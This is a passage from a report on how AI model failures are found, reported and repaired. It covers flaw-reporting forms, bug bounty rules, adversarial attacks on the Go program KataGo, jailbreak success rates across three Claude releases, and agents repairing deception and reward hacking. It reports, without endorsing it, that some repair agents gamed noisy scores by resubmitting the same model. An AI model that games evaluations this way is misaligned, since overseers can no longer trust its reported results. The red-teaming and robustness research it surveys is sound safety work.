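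Some repairs were changes to the documentation. A policy researcher noticed that the model card seemed to support legal advice, then showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up. The reviewers changed the card to say that the model was not suitable for this use. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to prevent harm among responsible users, but they didn't test whether people read the card, and the model still answered legal questions. A maintainer can change the stated requirement so that an output no longer counts as a failure, so a count of resolved reports should separate these cases from changes to the model.

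### One form for several recipients

The DEF CON participants reported to a single maintainer sitting in the same room. For a flaw that affects several companies, a reporter has to find and complete a different form for each one. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine offered a way to make a report public, and eight had arrangements for sharing reports with other organisations. The forms also differed greatly in length:

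| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (on Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (on HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

FLARE-AI, in the last row, is the researchers' own open-source system. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about early versions. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30 in all, showing only those relevant to the case. The paper lists the six as the reporter's identity, the system, the type of flaw, a description, its effects and the time, although elsewhere it describes contact details as optional.

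Someone reporting a flaw first states whether harm has already occurred, whether the flaw could be exploited maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the flaw involves such images, the reporting program stops the report and shows which authorities to contact, because possessing them can be a crime even for someone reporting them. Otherwise, the program produces a file that the recipients' software can read and suggests where to send it.

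The experts also changed how the form measures severity. Some pointed out that sycophancy or subtle misinformation can look minor for one person and still do serious harm to society, so reporters now rate harm to individuals and harm to society separately. On a form with a single scale, each person who noticed the GPT-4o failure might have given it a low score.

A report can be inconsistent even when it follows a structured form. The paper's sample report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A maintainer who relied only on the system field might investigate the wrong model.

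*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the system released on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. For the rest, it produced a list of suitable recipients and a file to download. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* names one working connection, to the system that the university's CERT Coordination Center uses to handle software vulnerabilities. Experts there review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Neither announcement gives the number of reports delivered or flaws repaired. Longpre and colleagues list the effects on reporting rates and on the speed of handling reports as questions for future research.

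Easier reporting could also make the recipients' work harder. Otto (2026) reported in October, in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*, that AI-generated security reports had overwhelmed the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and that some had stopped accepting them. Those reports concern bugs in ordinary code, but searches for model failures can produce just as many. EMBERS, the program that altered questions for research agents, generated 8,340 inputs marked as failures. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 35 working weeks to read them. If a reporter sends a poor report to a dozen companies at once, someone at each company has to check it.

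Reporters can reduce this load by grouping failures and sending one report for each failure mode, with a few examples and a failure rate on held-out inputs. Recipients can do the easiest checks first, as the DEF CON reviewers did. They can also prioritize reports from people with a good record, as Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. But this is hard to combine with anonymous reporting and may disadvantage an ordinary user who has found one serious problem.

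### Which failures companies pay for

A *bug bounty* is a payment for reporting a flaw under published rules. These rules show which model failures companies are willing to pay people to report.

| Bounty | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | Certain security and abuse problems in AI products | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues |
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language or easily found information |
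| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | One prompt that defeats the safeguards on a fixed set of biological questions, with smaller awards possible for partial success | Models other than GPT-5.6 and, until July 27, GPT-5.5 |

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google still wants to hear about the excluded problems. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded jailbreaks and factual errors in a user's own session, and told people to report them through a separate channel.

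OpenAI (2026) requires a reported attack to work at least 50% of the time if it hijacks someone's agent through third-party text, such as text on a web page the agent reads. Whether a report meets this standard depends partly on the number of attempts. An attack that works 40% of the time on average has a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding in at least 50 of 100.

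The reproducibility standard saves OpenAI from investigating failures it can't reproduce, but it also excludes some dangerous ones. If 10,000 agents read a page with an attack that works 1% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them. The bounty pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems, according to SecurityWeek.

The biology bounty defines failure even more precisely, which leaves little room to dispute whether an attack succeeded. In its first version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a single prompt had to get answers to five specified questions from one model in one product, starting from an empty conversation and without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty permanent, but participants must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

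Sycophancy and goblins would not fit any category listed in these bounties, although OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. So maintainers have to learn about most everyday failures through complaints, ratings and their own monitoring.

### Publishing a failure before the repair

A confidentiality agreement keeps the details of an attack from people who might misuse them, but it can also leave users, and developers whose models share the weakness, unaware of the risk. People who report failures without such an agreement have to decide when to publish. A common practice in software security is to tell the maintainer privately and wait 90 days before publishing.

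Delaying publication does not always lead to an earlier repair. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that developers had made few visible changes in response to published attacks. It describes one exception, in which researchers told OpenAI about an attack on ChatGPT 90 days before publishing their paper. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and banned it in its terms of use, but only after the paper came out. Publicity may have forced the change, or the repair may simply have taken about three months.

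Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes flaws partly by whether waiting to publish them is likely to help. Transluce tells the developer first about a security vulnerability, which it defines as a reproducible problem that malicious people could soon exploit and that has a specific technical fix. It puts most of the problems it finds in models' behaviour in a separate category. This distinction makes sense for a case like GPT-4o's flattery, because describing that failure would have helped attackers little but could have immediately made users more suspicious of the model's praise.

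## Whether repairing found failures makes a model more reliable

The heating company's engineer now has the housing association's report about messages that ask about a bill and then report a leak. She writes several hundred new messages of this kind and trains the model on them. The repair could have any of these results:

- *The reported input passes.* The model files the tenant's message as urgent.
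- *The failure mode is gone.* The model also files other messages of this kind correctly.
- *The model is more reliable overall.* It makes fewer mistakes on the company's mail as a whole.

Each result needs its own test. To test the tenant's message, she sends the same words again. The old model misfiled them in 9 of 10 attempts. If the new model files them correctly 30 times in a row, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the remaining elicitation probability. But a model could pass this test by learning only that sentence.

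To check whether the repair fixed the failure mode, she needs to test the model on messages that nobody used in the repair. Three hundred random ones without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1%. She should also test closely related messages, such as ones that ask about an appointment and then report a leak. If people might try to defeat the model, she has to search for failures again, because the first search looked for weaknesses in the old model. AdaTest's repair loop repeated the search after each round of training.

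To check overall reliability, she runs both versions on 20,000 random messages. Suppose they disagree on 54. Staff need to label only those, because both versions score the same on the rest. The new model is right on 30 and the old one on 24, including "Thanks for fixing the leak, could you send the bill?", which the new model wrongly marks as urgent. If the repair had made no overall difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about half the time, so this result is little evidence of an improvement. A split of 30 to 8 would be good evidence, because one at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

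### KataGo and its retrained attackers

These results can differ widely, as they did for the Go program KataGo. In December 2022, after an otherwise weak attacker had beaten KataGo by capturing rings of stones, KataGo's creator, David Wu, added the attack to the program's training. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's training games against itself started from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions.

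By May 2023, the repaired KataGo, playing without look-ahead, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original attacker, according to the researchers' web page *Early adversarial training*. After further training against the repaired KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did the same with two later versions. The table shows how ring attackers trained against each version performed.

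| KataGo version | Time spent training on ring positions | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 65,536 | 56% |

The repair helped, since none of the later attackers matched the original 97% win rate. But as KataGo trained on more ring positions, the attackers' win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%, even though Wu had added positions from the newest attacks in February 2024. Each version faced a different attacker, so the win rate may have risen because the attackers improved, not because KataGo got worse.

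The December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to rings, which even a perfect repair of the ring weakness would not have fixed. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented it, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survived. This attack worked much less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

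People could still use the ring attacks too. *Positional adversarial training*, another of the researchers' web pages, describes how an expert on the team learned the attacks from the attackers' games. One attack took more than 20 attempts to work against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. A later attack, which builds a bigger ring, worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

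Tseng and colleagues next tried to exhaust the possible attacks by repeating the repair. They trained the June 2022 version of KataGo against the ring attacker, then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo, and kept alternating for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against that attacker at 256 visits. It usually beat all the earlier attackers as well. But after the researchers trained the attacker one last time, it won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this attacker took 26% as much computation as training the final KataGo, if KataGo's total includes the computation used to train the earlier attackers.

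*Iterated adversarial training* also reports on a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. Its training started from an early copy of the original attacker that did not yet build rings. With less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo, it learned its own ring attack, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A second new attacker won 91.5% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

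These repairs made KataGo much better against attackers it had already faced and somewhat better against new ones, but weaker at ordinary Go. The June 2022 version won 66% of its games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

The design of KataGo's network may have been at fault. It was a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu had suggested that it learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. A *transformer*, the design used in most language models, can directly compare any two points on the board.

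Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network. It won two of three games against professionals, and *Vision transformer*, their page about it, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The original ring attacker had never played against this program but still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution. The researchers suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself, but they can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

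Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, have since built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and does better against the known attack. They played 720 games against the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The mixed network lost 23.91% of the games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's history suggests that a new attacker would win more often. KataGo's developers released their own transformer networks in summer 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, describes stronger analysis but gives no results against ring attacks.

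### What the attacks shared and what they cost

Apart from the trick with two stones, all these attacks ended with the capture of a ring. The rings differed in size and position, and in the shape of the attacker's small group inside. These differences mattered a lot to KataGo, but they hardly matter to a person, because the defence is always to capture the group inside before the ring is captured. Although "it misjudges rings" correctly described the failure mode, KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training games without learning the general rule.

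Tseng and colleagues use this contrast to define a standard. They call a program *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a much better result. None of the repaired versions met this standard, since an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time.

They also measure robustness by the attacker's costs. For a fixed amount of look-ahead, let

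C(w) = the least computation that can train an attacker to win at least a share w of games

C(0.5) cannot exceed the cost of training the program, because training an equally strong copy would be enough to win half of the games. Each successful attack gives an upper limit on C(w), but a failed attack doesn't give a lower limit.

Repair made some attacks require more computation. The attacker produced by the nine rounds took 7,337 processor-days to train, more than three times as many as the original attacker, and won only 59% of games at 4,096 visits. But building on an existing attacker takes far less additional computation. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3,671 processor-days to train, but 3,378 of those had gone into an attacker the researchers already had. The additional 293 were about 0.7% of the computation used to train that version of KataGo.

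### Three Claude releases under the same attacks

Language models change in many ways between releases, so an outsider usually can't isolate the effect of one repair. But an outsider can still run the same attacks on each release. Franco (2026) did this in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories on three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its update Fable 5.1.

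All three models faced two automated attacks, one that adapts to the model's replies and one that makes a single attempt without feedback. This gave 15,652 attempts per model. Five judge models from different companies assessed the apparent successes, and Franco counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of them rated the reply harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
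| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive attack, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive attack, only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Single-attempt attack, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Single-attempt attack, only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then tripled in Fable 5.1. Franco stands by the direction of this last change but not its exact size, because he used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, and a better attacker would raise the rate even if the target were no weaker. Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many judges had to agree, but if only one or two had to agree, Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1.

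On requests that threaten children's safety, Fable 5.1 was less vulnerable than Fable 5 to one attack but more vulnerable to another. The adaptive attack's success rate fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Franco takes this as evidence that targeted repair works, although his tests can't show what Anthropic changed. The other attack succeeded on 34 of these requests, up from one, so the total for both attacks only fell from 77 to 75. A maintainer who tested this category with the adaptive attack alone would have concluded that the risk had nearly halved.

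Some gains lasted. Opus 4.8 gave harmful help in 9.24% of attempts about cybersecurity, compared with 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1.

### Refusing more and being more robust

Fable 5 often returned nothing at all, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Franco therefore separates how often a model replies from how often its replies are harmful:

success rate = share of attempts that get a reply × success rate among those attempts

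The table implies that Opus 4.8 replied to about 84% of the adaptive attack's attempts and Fable 5 to about 52%. When the models replied, the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate, 10.13% for Opus 4.8 and 9.74% for Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage against this attack came from replying less often. For the single-attempt attack, the success rates still differed greatly when the models replied, so Franco considers that a real difference in robustness.

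A maintainer can lower the attack success rate by making the model refuse more requests, including legitimate ones. Franco tested only harmful requests, so his results don't show how many harmless ones each model would refuse. An empty reply is still a successful defence for someone worried only about harmful output.

The comparison among replies also has a weakness, because the models replied to different sets of requests. The requests Fable 5 didn't reply to may have been the ones most, or least, likely to draw a harmful reply. The 9.74% therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if Fable 5 replied to every request.

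### Repairs by automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested at Anthropic whether AI agents could repair ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to repair a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received its scores and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

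The agents tried to improve three to five public tests of the behaviour at once. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results of the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises a repair that works on some tests and not on others. If a repair closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three tests, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If any test does not improve, the geometric mean is zero.

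The researchers also tested whether a repair worked on new kinds of input, using a test that the agents never saw, Petri audits with up to five turns of conversation, and models up to 4.7 times larger. They protected general ability by rejecting any repair that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

| Behaviour | Share of the gap closed by the best repair |
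|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) | 79% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

These percentages are probably a little high, because each is the best of many noisy results, typically about 150. If 150 models each had a true accuracy of 80% and took a 400-question test, the top one would score about 85% by luck. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in 26 of those the agent exploited this noise by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score.

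The results on new inputs are therefore more informative. The top-scoring repair beat the original model on the unseen test for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues then used that test to choose which repairs to examine further, so they relied on Petri for an independent check. On Petri, the repaired models did better than the original on almost every behaviour and conversation length. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to new inputs.

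This is good evidence that a repair can reach beyond the inputs used to make it, but it doesn't show that the models became reliable. Petri adapts within a conversation, but nobody trained an attacker against the repaired models, which is what defeated KataGo's repairs. The three ability tests are not designed to detect whether a model has started refusing harmless requests. The researchers also did not check whether the gains survive extensive later training on other tasks. Finally, an agent can't improve a score for a failure that nobody knows how to measure.

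In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on all ten behaviours together, because repairing one can make another worse, and the researchers rejected repairs that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of being tested. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents were optimising the Petri score in this experiment, so it was no longer an independent check.

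### What a repair is worth

Repairs are worth making even if part of the failure mode remains. The heating company's customers aren't trying to defeat its model, so they won't look for new wording that makes it fail after a repair. If a repair prevents 80% of the failures on their leak messages and causes no new ones, it will keep doing so as long as the model and the kinds of messages they send stay the same.

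Repairs also stop attackers who can copy a published method but can't adapt it, and they can take less computation than the attacks. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, if researchers can find ways to generate them with less computation. They also suggest defences that keep updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it.

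A maintainer who uses the same failures to repair a model and to measure it can overestimate how much the model has improved. Suppose a model has 100 separate failure modes, each causing one failure per 100,000 messages, so it fails on one message in 1,000. Testers find ten of these modes and build a test from them. After the maintainer repairs all ten, the failure rate on the test falls from 100% to zero, but the failure rate in use falls only from 1 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000.

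Held-out tests lose their value more slowly. Each time a maintainer uses one to choose between repairs, the choice favours models that happen to do well on that test, as it did when Chen and colleagues used their unseen test to select repairs. The old failing inputs can still reveal when a repaired fault returns in a later version. But measuring the failure rate in ordinary use requires a fresh random sample of that use, and measuring resistance to attack requires a new attacker with access to the repaired model and a stated budget.
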